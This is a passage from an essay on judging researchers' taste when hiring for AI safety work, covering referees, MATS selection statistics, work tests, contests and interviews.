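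The estimate also depends on which average the assessor uses. If half of all projects in Clara's laboratory are hits, the assessor should add five imaginary hits instead of two. Her three hits in five projects then give an estimate of 53%, barely above the 50% that any member of the laboratory could expect. That estimate applies only while she stays there, since nobody knows how much of the laboratory's success she would repeat elsewhere.

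Abandoned projects also change the estimate. A candidate with three published hits who mentions two failures appears to have succeeded in three of five projects. If there were really 12 failures, the record is three in 15 and the estimate falls from 33% to 20%, the same as for an average researcher. But it would be unfair to count ten ideas dropped after a day each as ten failures, because dropping them quickly was probably good judgment. One solution is to count only projects that took at least a month, for every candidate and for the field's average.

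### When AI can write the papers

Publication counts were a poor guide to judgment before AI could write papers, and they are now worse. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, publicly lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that submissions to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

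Besides volume, the organisers of STOC worry that AI tools let people solve important open problems without understanding the problems or the reasons for studying them. Such an author might be unable to say why the question matters or what to try next, which is what an assessor of taste most wants to know. Acceptance by a conference has also become weaker evidence. In *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?*, Jessica reports receiving ICLR reviews of which about half scored above 50% on an AI-text detector.

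A researcher's taste can still show in work done with AI. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, distinguishes papers in which a person asked the questions and AI answered them from papers in which AI did both. Someone who repeatedly asks AI good questions may have excellent taste and no technical skill. STOC requires authors to disclose substantial AI use, which could in principle reveal who asked the question. But Fortnow expects that once committees use these disclosures to judge people, authors will word them carefully and perhaps misleadingly.

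There is little sign so far that AI has changed who succeeds. Ibrahim and Zaki compared the same programmers before and after the release of ChatGPT and found no change in how much the stable personal factor mattered. But their data end in September 2025, and they could rule out only fairly large changes.

A group of theory faculty has proposed two hiring rules, which Fortnow endorses. Committees would consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. They would also examine more thoroughly than before whether candidates understand those works, for example through a blackboard talk or longer technical interviews.

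In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts reports that many European institutions already judge candidates on about three papers. She argues that this removes the reward for producing papers in bulk, since a new paper helps only if it is better than the candidate's third-best. She publishes about one paper a year and has found stable employment.

The limit does make luck harder to see. A researcher with an average hit rate of 20% has only a 6% chance of getting at least three hits from five projects, but a 96% chance from 30. The committee would see three excellent papers in either case. AI is making it easier to attempt 30 projects, so a committee that reads only three papers should also ask how many other projects the candidate tried. Huiberts's committees see a full publication list, but it wouldn't include failed projects.

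STOC addresses the problem of understanding by requiring a 20 to 30 minute video with every submission. Its *Author Video Instructions* require a visible human author to explain the problem, why the results are interesting, the main proof ideas and the difficulties the authors overcame. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) warns that this could disadvantage non-native English speakers.

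A video is also limited as evidence of taste. Only one author has to appear, so a video about a five-author paper may reveal nothing about the other four. And a capable person can learn to explain a problem that a supervisor or an AI model chose. To find out whether the candidate chose the problem, an assessor can ask which other problems they considered that month and why they turned them down.

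## References, vouching and chains of trust

A candidate can prepare a good answer about why they chose a problem, but a colleague who sat in the same meetings for six months knows whether it is true. The colleague also saw which ideas the candidate dropped, how often the candidate needed guidance, and what they did when an experiment failed.

According to MATS, the people it interviewed about hiring in late 2025 considered direct experience of working with someone, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, the best evidence about a candidate, far better than credentials, interviews or even publications. Such evidence helps them predict how much of their scarce supervision time a recruit will need. This finding describes what hirers value, which may differ from what works, and it rests on impressions from 23 conversations. It also suits MATS, since a fellowship with a well-known mentor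 is one of the main ways to get such an endorsement.

### What makes a referee worth listening to

The interviewees gave little weight to ordinary academic praise ("every professor says their students are brilliant"). They trusted calibrated referees, whose past recommendations an assessor can check against how the candidates turned out.

A referee's praise is more informative the more often they give it to strong researchers than to others. Suppose a mentor has called 60% of her strong researchers exceptional, but only 20% of the others. Her praise is three times as likely for a strong researcher, so it triples the odds that a new candidate is strong, raising a 10% chance to 25%. If a professor calls 95% of his strong students brilliant, but also 90% of the others, his praise raises a 10% chance only to 10.5%.

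Hardly any assessors have figures like these, and most rely on memory. *Some surprising hiring practices I follow*, by a hiring manager and grantmaker with more than ten years' experience in effective altruism organisations, recommends finding referees who have worked with both the assessor and the applicant. The assessor then knows roughly how good the referee is at the skill in question and how effusive they usually are. In a small field, such a referee is also vouching for the applicant, because overselling a weak one would damage the referee's credibility with someone they expect to meet again.

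The people who know a candidate best often have a conflict of interest. They may be friends, or work in a lab that would gain prestige from the candidate's grant. The same hiring manager argues against excluding these people, and prefers to discount their opinions according to how serious the conflict is. That seems right for taste in particular, since an impartial stranger has rarely watched the candidate make research decisions.

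The organisations in the MATS study also wanted each fellow to leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, execution speed, communication and independence. Some warned that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. The halo effect is another problem. A mentor's overall opinion of a fellow might shape all four ratings, as seems to happen with MATS's existing mentor ratings. Asking mentors to support each rating with a specific decision would at least make this easier to notice.

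Emergency medicine in the United States has used such forms since 1995, when the directors of its training programmes replaced free-form letters with a standard one (Hegarty, Hegarty and colleagues, 2025, *A 30-year History of the Emergency Medicine Standardized Letter of Evaluation*). The 2012 version asked referees to place a student among their peers, for example in the top 10%, and to say whether they themselves sat on the committee that ranks applicants. Readers read the standard letters faster than narrative ones and agreed more about them.

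Ratings were still inflated after the change. Referees who write few letters give higher ratings than those who write many, and rating habits still vary widely between institutions. Setting every score to the midpoint by default, with a warning when a referee picks an extreme, made the ratings less lenient. Research on whether the letters predict later performance is still limited, although national data presented in 2025 linked them to trainees' progress ratings and to finishing the programme.

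### Questions that bring out taste

General questions tend to get general praise. If an assessor asks Clara's supervisor what she was like, he may say that she was bright and hard-working, which is also true of many people with poor taste. He has to think harder if the assessor asks which of her project choices he would have made differently. He might answer that he wanted to enlarge the dataset, but she insisted on trying the short stories first and was right. He might add that he would have given up on repairing the probe after one week instead of three.

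Disagreement with a referee doesn't count against a candidate by itself, since the referee may have been the one with the worse judgment. The assessor therefore needs to ask how each disagreement turned out. Other questions in the same spirit include:

- When did the candidate last change your mind about what to work on?
- What did they want to try that you talked them out of, and would you still do so?
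- How long did they usually keep going after a result that should have worried them?
- If you gave them six months and no topic, what would they work on, and would you want to read the result?
- Who else have you supervised at the same stage, and which of them chose problems better?

General hiring guides contain useful versions of these questions. Holloway's *Designing Reference Questions* suggests asking a referee who shared a project with the candidate which parts each of them did, and why. The Manager's Handbook recommends asking what the candidate needed to improve "back then", because referees talk more freely about weaknesses that the candidate may since have overcome. It also recommends asking for a score out of ten and the reasons for it. None of these sources offers evidence that its questions predict performance. The only argument for them is that referees reveal more when they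 have to describe a decision than when they can just describe the candidate in adjectives.

Assessors who seek out referees the candidate didn't name can cause harm. Someone who often receives such requests says, in a comment on the hiring manager's post, that they turn most of them down. An enquiry can reveal to a current manager that the candidate is looking for another job. A referee may also stay silent because of a legal agreement not to disparage the candidate, or the reverse, and the assessor may misread the silence. Asking for the candidate's consent avoids most of these problems but makes references somewhat less candid.

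Jacob Kaplan-Moss, who writes about hiring, checks references only once he has decided to make an offer. In his experience, they seldom help him distinguish between candidates and work better as a safety net. His view is sensible when the candidate has picked the referees and the assessor has never met them, but it's less persuasive when the referee is a mentor who has supervised twenty similar people and the assessor knows that mentor well.

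### What recommendations have predicted in other fields

The best-known summary of the evidence, *A Meta‐analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014), found that letters had positive but weak correlations with several measures of students' performance. Letters did add some information about who would finish a degree, which depends heavily on motivation.

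*Rethinking Graduate Admissions*, a review of selection methods, reports that reference letters add little to test scores and undergraduate grades in predicting degree completion and academics' ratings of students, and nothing in predicting graduate grades. It also reports that referees agree poorly about the same person. In one experiment, candidates with inflated letters were more likely to get the job even when readers knew about the inflation.

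NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014) points out that most of the meta-analysis's estimates combine only five or six studies, and none combines more than 16. The studies also had to turn each letter into a number, whereas most readers form an overall impression and may lose what little information a letter contains. NeoAcademic advises scoring each letter, say from 1 to 10, and combining that score with the others by a fixed rule.

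Some letters of recommendation can be informative even if most are not. *What aspects of letters of recommendation predict performance in medical school?* (2014) reports that very few features of a letter predicted how students did at one medical school. Two of the exceptions were a rating as "the best" among peers and a letter from an employer or supervisor. Both were associated with election to an honour society.

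Research supervisors predict students' success better still in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O'Connell and Cook, 2017). The study followed 280 doctoral students at the University of North Carolina whose referees, typically former research advisors, had rated them from 1 (exceptional) to 5 (below average). Students who went on to publish at least three first-author papers had an average rating of 1.60, compared with 1.93 for those who had only been minor authors and 1.82 for those who had published nothing. Only the gap between 1.60 and 1.93 was statistically significant. Test scores, grades, months of research experience and interview ratings didn't separate the groups.

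All of these students had won a place, so range restriction weakened every predictor. The referees' ratings still showed a difference, but a count of papers measures productivity rather than taste.

The closest thing to a test of calibrated referees comes from economics. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) analysed 6,320 applications to a leading doctoral programme. More than half of the referees' ratings put the applicant in the top 5%. Of the roughly 10,800 referees, 69% wrote only one letter in seven years, while the 7% who wrote at least five supplied almost a third of all letters.

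Referees who wrote more than one letter distinguished more sharply between applicants. When an applicant had both repeat and one-time referees, the repeat referees gave lower ratings on average. Admissions committees seem to have noticed these differences. Among applicants with the same test scores and equally favourable references, those with three repeat referees had four to five times the odds of entering a top-ten programme of those with none. However, repeat referees were also more eminent, so committees may have been responding to famous names.

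Bai and colleagues then checked who had become an assistant professor at a top-ten department five or six years later. They combined the referees' ratings and the wording of their letters into one score. Among people who had attended similarly ranked doctoral programmes, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 40% higher odds of getting such a job. Test scores no longer made a clear difference. Only 52 people in the sample got these jobs, and getting a prestigious post partly reflects what other economists admire. Still, the referees seem to have known something in advance that test scores didn't measure.

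These results are consistent with both the weak average in the meta-analysis and the enthusiasm of alignment hiring managers. Most letters come from people who have little basis for comparison and strong reasons to be kind, but a few come from people who have seen many researchers and are willing to rank them.

### What a referee from the field adds at MATS

For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS asked applicants for up to two referees, and an AI model sorted the referees by type. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6% of the applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of the others. No other type of referee made as large a difference.

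MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports how such people performed, using mentors' ratings of 86 fellows from the previous cohort on a ten-point scale. The last column below shows how much higher or lower the average rating was for fellows with each type of referee than for fellows without that type.

| Type of referee | Ranked, with this type | Ranked, without | Difference in mentor rating (fellows with this type) |
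|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 19.6% | 7.2% | +0.33 (32) |
| Government or policy | 12.2% | 8.3% | −0.15 (5) |
| Academic, AI or machine learning | 11.3% | 7.1% | −0.49 (40) |
| Academic, social science, humanities or policy | 10.3% | 8.4% | 0.00 (10) |
| AI industry | 10.2% | 8.3% | −0.33 (21) |
| Academic, other science or engineering | 9.7% | 8.3% | +0.52 (9) |
| Other industry | 4.4% | 9.2% | −0.31 (5) |

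The gap between 19.6% and 7.2% overstates what the referees contributed. The comparison group includes 412 applicants with no recorded referee, many of whom had probably left the process early. Excluding them raises the 7.2% to 8.9%. Applicants with a referee in the field have usually also worked in it, and mentors could see that from the rest of the application. Among the 791 applicants to empirical streams, knowing only whether someone had such a referee gave an AUC of 0.568, little better than guessing, partly because so few people had one.

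For the previous cohort, MATS also checked whether the referee's affiliation helped predict mentor ratings beyond what its reviewers' scores already predicted. Among 59 fellows, those scores explained 18.3% of the variation in mentor ratings, and adding whether the fellow had a referee at an AI safety organisation did not change that figure. The most likely explanation is that the reviewers had already given credit for the same things, since their scores covered motivation to work on AI safety. The analysis could also have missed a modest effect, because it covered so few fellows, all of whom had been accepted.

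Neither analysis tests the hiring managers' main claim, because both record where the referee worked but not what the referee wrote, so a mentor's warning would count the same as a mentor's praise. MATS already has better data, since it sends referees a form with its own questions. If it compared the answers with later mentor ratings, it could find out which questions predict those ratings and which referees deserve more weight.

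MATS instead recommends highlighting to mentors which applicants have a referee at an AI safety organisation. That seems unwise on this evidence, because mentors already see the references and a highlighted label would encourage them to count the same fact twice.

### When two references are really one

The error from double counting is easy to work out using odds. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. A reference that triples the odds makes them 3 to 9, or 25%. If a second referee has independently formed an equally favourable opinion, the odds triple again to 9 to 9, or 50%. But if the second referee is only repeating what the first one told them, the assessor has learned nothing new and the chance is still 25%.

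| Favourable references | Chance if all are independent | Chance if the rest echo the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 90% | 25% |

An assessor who hears the same praise from four people may therefore feel almost certain about a candidate who has only a one-in-four chance of being good enough. The mistake is easy to make in a small field where people know one another and often share opinions about research.

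Most pairs of references fall between these extremes. Two people who supervised the same project may never have discussed the candidate, but both saw the same lucky result. If the second opinion multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 3, the chance rises from 25% to 33%. A referee from a different project would usually add more, even if they knew the candidate less well.

A reference can also repeat the CV. Suppose a referee admires Clara mainly because her paper on lie detection has so many citations. An assessor who has already credited her for the paper should give her little extra credit for the reference. The supervisor's account of her insisting on the short stories is new information, because an assessor can't tell from the paper whose idea it was.

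It helps to ask each referee what they saw for themselves. The Manager's Handbook advises discounting anyone who knows the candidate's work only by hearsay. It also helps to ask where a referee first heard that the candidate was good, before mentioning anyone else's praise.

### How MATS delegates the choice of mentors

Vouching can also replace direct assessment. MATS staff can't be experts in every branch of AI safety, so they choose advisors, who help choose mentors, who choose fellows, who often choose their own projects. MATS calls this a "chain of trust" and has described how it worked for the winter 2024–25 programme. Some funders delegate similarly by giving outsiders money to regrant or by hiring temporary grantmakers.

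For that programme, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows between them, when MATS expected to take 80. To find advisors, MATS listed about 100 candidates and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. They came from safety nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmaking organisations.

The advisors gave each applicant an overall score from 1 to 10, mostly within their own areas. They could also state their confidence, declare conflicts of interest and suggest how many fellows the person should have. All but one of the applicants were scored by at least three advisors, and the median applicant had four scores. MATS generally accepted people who averaged 7 or more. It also accepted some of those between 5 and 7 to broaden the range of research, partly because it suspected that its advisors had biases.

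The process left room for discretion. MATS accepted one very prominent researcher who came forward after the point when it had expected to settle the numbers. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from earlier fellows and its own research managers. It eventually took 77 fellows.

| Research area | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% |
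| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% |

Interpretability researchers had the lowest acceptance rate, although half the advisors worked on interpretability. The advisors may have been stricter with people in their own area, or the area may have attracted more weak applicants, but the published figures aren't detailed enough to tell.

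With several scores per applicant, the first link should separate strong mentors from weak ones fairly reliably, though less so near the cut-offs. The next link is more doubtful, because admiring someone's research gives an advisor good reason to trust that person's taste in problems but much less reason to trust their taste in people. Only returning mentors had a record in the programme that MATS could check.

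The chain can also lead employers to count one person's judgment twice. If a MATS mentor picks a fellow, supervises them and then recommends them, an employer may treat the place at MATS and the recommendation as separate endorsements. The recommendation does add three months of observation, but a mentor may be slow to admit having chosen badly.

### The dispute over anonymous advisors

MATS at first kept its advisors' names secret and published only how many worked in each field. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that outsiders couldn't audit a chain of trust from these counts. Knowing that an advisor had worked at a leading AI company, or was interested in a certain research area, told him very little about their judgment. He wanted MATS to be more specific or, ideally, to name the advisors, so that particular people would be accountable.

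MATS replied that it had promised not to name advisors without their consent. It compared the arrangement to anonymous peer review, in which reviewers can be honest without fear of reprisals and readers rely on the editors. MATS's staff and its main funders filled the editors' role. MATS accepted that a list of names without the scores might satisfy the public and still protect the advisors.

Habryka suggested letting advisors choose whether to be named. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder in the field, had named only a minority of its recommenders, and he thought even this helped. He also disputed the comparison to anonymous peer review, arguing that it has an unimpressive record and that reviewers were not anonymous for most of the history of science.

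MATS later named 10 of the 12 advisors, including Neel Nanda and Adam Gleave, and the other two asked to stay anonymous. It named five more who joined for summer 2025, when 115 people applied to be mentors. It also said it ignored advisors' ratings of themselves, which implies that some advisors were applying too.

Habryka was right that the names matter. A reader who knows the field can now judge whether the advisors have good taste and whether they all think alike, which wasn't possible from the original figures. MATS had a good reason to keep individual scores private, since few researchers would openly give a colleague 4 out of 10. But the names alone don't show whether the advisors chose well. MATS could test that without exposing anyone by publishing how well mentors' average scores predicted their fellows' later ratings of them or the fellows' later work.

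### Who is left out

Trusting known referees favours applicants who already know them. Only 250 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, or 11%, had a referee at an AI safety organisation. Those without one include people changing careers, people who live far from the field's main centres and students whose supervisors work on something else. *Rethinking Graduate Admissions* raises the same concern about who has important people to recommend them to universities.

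In Bai and colleagues' data, only 4% of applicants from the most selective American universities had no repeat referee, compared with 11% to 17% in groups split by sex and by whether applicants were American. The strongest references were scarce, and people who had already got through one selective process had better access to them.

Suppose two candidates are equally able, and an assessor initially gives each a 10% chance of being good enough. The first has a reference that raises the assessor's estimate to 25%. The second has worked just as well, but for someone the assessor has never heard of, so the estimate stays near 10%. If the employer interviews only candidates above 20%, the second won't get an interview. They also won't get the job in which a well-known researcher could have watched them work, so they may have the same problem a year later.

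Of the 189 MATS applicants whom streams ranked, 140 had no referee at an AI safety organisation, so lacking one is far from an absolute barrier there. The barrier may be higher at organisations that give the most weight to a trusted colleague's endorsement, but they publish no comparable figures.

When an assessor doesn't know a candidate's referee, specific questions help, because a stranger's detailed account of a disagreement is informative even if their praise isn't, and the assessor can check parts of it against drafts or messages. It also matters how the assessor records a missing endorsement. If nobody in the field knows the candidate, there is no evidence from this source for or against them, which is different from a former mentor hesitating when asked.

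## Work tests and interviews

Candidates can show good judgment by doing some research, even if the assessor doesn't know their referees. Many alignment programmes therefore set work tests, which are graded tasks that resemble the real work. Two of the best documented are the project Neel Nanda sets for applicants to his MATS stream and the research-taste test that several hundred MATS applicants took in 2026.

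### Nanda's twelve-hour project

Nanda asks applicants to do a small piece of interpretability research. For the programme that began in January 2026, they chose their own problem, with a long list of suggestions to draw on, and spent about 12 hours on it, with a limit of 20. They could read and practise for as long as they liked beforehand. They then sent him a write-up of what they had learned. It included a summary, on which they could spend up to two more hours. He also accepted existing work but held it to a higher standard.

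He looks for a clear hypothesis, evidence for and against it, and an honest account of both. His criteria include technical skill, clear writing, scepticism, pragmatism and taste, which here means choosing an interesting problem and making good decisions while working on it. Ideally, he also learns something new from the application.

Suppose an applicant called Dev has noticed that a language model makes more mistakes in arithmetic when the user claims to be a beginner. He spends the first of his 12 hours reading the model's written reasoning in thirty cases, rather than training a probe on its internal activity, and finds that the model often rounds the numbers to keep things simple. When he edits out the rounding and lets the model continue, most of the mistakes disappear. He has an explanation by the fifth hour and spends the rest of the time trying to prove it wrong. An assessor can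 see from the write-up what Dev tried first, what made him change direction and how hard he tested his own idea. Dev's approach also fits Nanda's advice that applicants start with the obvious method and use complicated tools only if it isn't enough.

Nanda asks so much of applicants mainly because he wants the most promising people rather than those who look best on paper, and because he thinks the project is enough like real research that even rejected applicants learn from it. Five of the eight people he mentored in summer 2025 had little previous experience with interpretability. He describes his judgments of applicants' potential as very noisy, and no published study seems to compare project scores with later performance.

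Some evidence suggests that Nanda picks different people than a review of application materials would. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, 23 of his trainees also went through central selection for summer 2026, and 14 of them failed its second stage. Streams still ranked eight of those 14, about the same proportion as the five they ranked of the nine who passed. Nanda runs a separate selection process, so he may have ranked some of the eight himself. MATS concludes that the composite score correctly identified the 14 as below its bar, but this only repeats that their scores were low. The 14 trainees' later work would be a better test of who was right.

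Nanda's stream has since widened. MATS's *Neel Nanda* describes a pragmatic approach for winter 2027 that includes simple methods, such as reading and editing a model's chain of thought, as well as studies of its internals. This wider scope gives applicants more ways to show good judgment about problems, but it also makes their projects harder to compare.

### The MATS research-taste test

In the MATS test, everyone assesses the same hypothetical research direction, in an exercise called the "nanobot scenario". The test has two parts and produces an overall score and a grade. For summer 2026, each stream in the empirical track could decide whether to use it, and 393 applicants have a final score. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the grades with mentors' decisions:

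| Grade | Applicants | Average score | Went further with a stream | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 76% | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 62% | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 55% | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 42% | 12% |
| Cheated (misused AI tools) | 24 | 64.2 | 42% | 12% |

Mentors ranked a smaller share of applicants at each lower grade, but the test makes a poor cut-off. Rejecting everyone graded below expectations would have removed 50 applicants, including six whom mentors wanted. Rejecting the next grade up as well would have removed 25 of the 103 applicants whom mentors ranked.

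The overall score predicted who was ranked with an AUC of 0.63 (margin of error 0.57 to 0.69). This includes the 24 people marked as cheating, who scored well but were seldom ranked, so the AUC without them was probably a few hundredths higher.

The composite score had an AUC of 0.62 in the same group, but the comparison favors the taste test. MATS had used the composite to choose most of the applicants who reached mentors, and this range restriction lowers the composite's AUC, whereas MATS hadn't yet removed anyone for poor taste.

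The test's scores had almost no correlation with the composite (0.03), but they weren't just noise, because they predicted rankings and the two halves of the test agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.64). So the test measures something that the composite misses. It is harder to say whether that is taste, since people who write well or put more effort into an exercise would also do well on both halves.

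MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that combining the two scores raises the AUC from 0.62 to 0.67, though the margin of error for this improvement just includes zero. Adding the CodeSignal coding test, which had not predicted mentors' ratings in earlier cohorts, improved the composite by only 0.01, though in a larger group of applicants.

Mentors may have seen the test results before ranking applicants. MATS writes that streams looked past high scores when there was evidence of AI misuse, which implies that they saw at least some scores. If so, the AUC of 0.63 partly measures how much mentors trusted the test, and a bad test would have produced a similar figure if mentors trusted it. MATS could check how well the test works by hiding the scores from half the streams, or by comparing scores with mentor ratings at the end of the programme.

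MATS also suspects that letting streams opt in to the test inflated the AUC, because test-takers had higher composites than people who didn't take it. That difference seems unlikely to matter much, since the AUC compares test-takers only with one another and the composite was unrelated to the taste score. A more plausible problem is that the streams that opted in were the ones that cared most about what the test measures.

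A separate writing test for policy applicants was worse at distinguishing ranked applicants from unranked ones. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* says the test's scores were visibly higher for ranked applicants, but its table shows the same average (3.2) and median (3.5) for the 16 ranked applicants and the 66 unranked ones.

MATS has since given tests a larger role. For winter 2027, empirical applicants who pass the first stage take one or two standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill before they can apply to any stream. The coding assessment takes three to five hours.

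### Choices in designing a test

Only a test like Nanda's, in which applicants choose their own problem, shows whether someone can find a good one. But it also favors people who already know the field, and an applicant may do well because the problem they picked happened to work out. Giving everyone the same problem makes answers easier to compare, but it doesn't test the choice of problem, which matters most in a research career.

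The Astra fellowship, run by Constellation, gives all applicants the same starting point but requires them to decide which question to ask. An applicant's account, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), describes a five-hour assessment in which Astra supplied a topic and the applicant had to come up with hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation.

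Longer tests show more of a candidate's decisions, including when they gave up on something, but also take up a lot of applicants' time. The same applicant spent about 60 hours applying to seven programmes and received three offers. The MATS application took 22 of those hours and was unsuccessful, while the application to ERA, another fellowship, took three and a half and led to an offer. If 300 people each spent 12 hours on a project like Nanda's, the total would be 3,600 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

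Long unpaid tests also favour people with free evenings and savings. Paying all 300 applicants $40 an hour for a 12-hour test would cost $144,000, but paying only the best 30 would cost $14,400. An organisation could begin with a short unpaid exercise, then pay the best applicants to do a long one. In Nanda's process, the long project comes early and the stipend begins at the next stage.

Statisticians can estimate how much a longer test helps. If the scores on two similar parts have a correlation of *r*, the reliability of an average over *n* such parts is:

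reliability = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The two parts of the MATS taste test correlate at *r* = 0.64, so each part has a reliability of 0.64 and the two together have a reliability of 0.78. MATS proposes dropping one part because they overlap, but we would expect two measurements of the same ability to overlap, and dropping one makes the score noisier. A better reason to drop one is that, in MATS's results, Part 1 alone predicted rankings as well as the full score did.

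The same formula applies to graders. If one grader of a taste test has a reliability of 0.30, which is within the usual range for grant reviewers, the average of three graders' scores has a reliability of 0.56. A test that would correlate at 0.50 with later performance if graded perfectly would correlate at about 0.38 when three graders score it and 0.27 when one does.

Graders should preferably not know whose work they are reading. A grader who knows that a candidate studied at Stanford may read an ambiguous paragraph generously, and the assessor will then count Stanford twice, once from the CV and once through the test score. Anonymizing the work is easy for a set problem but harder for a project in a small field, where the topic may reveal the author.

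The assessor also has to decide what earns marks. Suppose candidates must evaluate a six-month plan to build a better lie detector for language models. If the grader thinks the plan is good and marks down anyone who disagrees, the test measures agreement with the grader. A rubric can instead give marks for naming the assumption the plan most depends on, proposing a quick way to check it, and stating what result would justify stopping. Two candidates could then reach opposite conclusions and both score highly. The rubric should also limit how many objections a candidate may raise, because someone who lists twenty will usually include the important one without recognising its importance.

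Even well-designed tests may rate the same people differently. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a MATS stream that uses its own five-hour research-engineering test. Among the 87 people who completed it in summer 2026, MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of only 0.05 between test scores and the composite. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, which lowers the correlation, and the true figure could be from about −0.17 to 0.26. The stream seems to have relied heavily on the test, since the six people who received offers averaged 31.8 and the 80 it rejected afterwards averaged 22.2. Yet 29% of those 80 were ranked by at least one other stream.

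### Open contests

An organisation can also publish a problem and let anyone try it. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, offered prizes for progress on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. ARC's example was an AI that guards a diamond. If a thief steals the diamond and tampers with the cameras so that it still appears to be there, the AI may know the diamond is gone, and the owners want the AI to tell them.

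Entrants had to propose a way to train such a system that would survive the counterexamples ARC had already published, and ARC then looked for new ones. A proposal could win a prize without solving the problem if it contained an idea that took some work to defeat. ARC's *ELK Prize Results* (2022) reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000.

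Contests appeal to assessors looking for talent because entrants need no degree, referee or previous connection to the field. The ARC format also resembles real theoretical research, in which people propose an idea, look for a case where it fails and try again. But it only tests judgment within a problem someone else has chosen, and it draws people who have several free weeks and already like that problem. An assessor can therefore infer little about someone who didn't win, and nothing about someone who didn't enter.

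Judging a contest also takes experts a lot of time, because they have to work out why each proposal fails. AI tools have made entries much easier to write, so an organiser who repeated the contest today might receive thousands, and assessing them has not become easier to the same extent. No published comparison seems to show whether ARC's winners became better researchers than other entrants.

### Interviews

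An interview lets the assessor adapt the questions to the candidate's answers. Many interviews in alignment are short and informal. One applicant to MATS in 2024 was invited to interviews with twelve mentors, most lasting 15 to 30 minutes. Some mentors wanted to brainstorm research ideas, while others asked nothing and offered to answer questions. Such conversations may help both sides decide whether they would enjoy working together, but they give the mentor little basis for comparing candidates.

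Some formats probably measure quick thinking more than taste. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* describes one applicant's interviews at ERA and Google DeepMind. ERA's online interview gave applicants 30 seconds to think about a question and five minutes to record an answer. At Google DeepMind, the applicant had about seven minutes for a coding problem and explained a solution without finishing it. The interviewer then asked about a research proposal that the applicant had written for the application and hardly thought about since. The applicant expected a rejection but got an offer.

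Interviewers can compare candidates much more easily in a live research discussion if they prepare the facts in advance. Suppose the interviewer tells every candidate that a model gives worse medical advice to users who make spelling mistakes, and asks what they would do first. One candidate proposes checking whether the misspelled questions are also shorter, and the interviewer says that they are. Another proposes retraining the model, and learns that this would take three weeks. The interviewer can give the same information to every candidate who asks for it, then see how quickly each one rules out dull explanations and whether they change their mind.

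The interviewer can also ask the candidate to critique a flawed paper, such as Anna's benchmark survey from the opening section. A weak candidate might complain that five benchmarks are too few or that the graph lacks error bars. A stronger one would notice that differences between the prompts could explain the result, and would suggest something like Ben's paired tasks. The best might add that the fix is worth making only if the answer would change how people use safety tests. An unpublished or altered paper is better, because a candidate may have read criticisms of a famous one. This exercise tests only part of taste, since people can be good at finding flaws without having good ideas of their own.

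Interviewers can also ask about a past decision. They might ask every candidate why they abandoned their last project, then press for details. Candidates can rehearse such stories, and those with more experience have more to choose from. But an interviewer can check a story about a real project with someone who was there, which isn't possible with an answer about an imaginary one.

No published study seems to have tested how well any of these three formats predicts research performance, so the evidence for them comes largely from other jobs.

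### What personnel research has found

Psychologists have studied hiring for about a century. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, combined 85 years of results and put work samples at the top, with structured interviews close behind. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores each answer on a scale written beforehand. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) revised the estimates downwards in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*:

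| Method | Correlation with job performance, Schmidt and Hunter | Correlation, Sackett and colleagues | Chance that the higher scorer of two is the better performer (2022 figure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |

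The last column converts each correlation *r* into a probability with the formula ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, which assumes that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. Even the best method ranks more than a third of pairs in the wrong order. A better method still helps when there are many applicants. An employer who hires the top fifth by structured interview can expect them to perform about 0.6 standard deviations better than the average applicant, compared with less than 0.3 for an unstructured interview.

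Most of the revisions come from a dispute about how far to adjust the observed correlations for range restriction. The usual formula is:

adjusted correlation = *ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))

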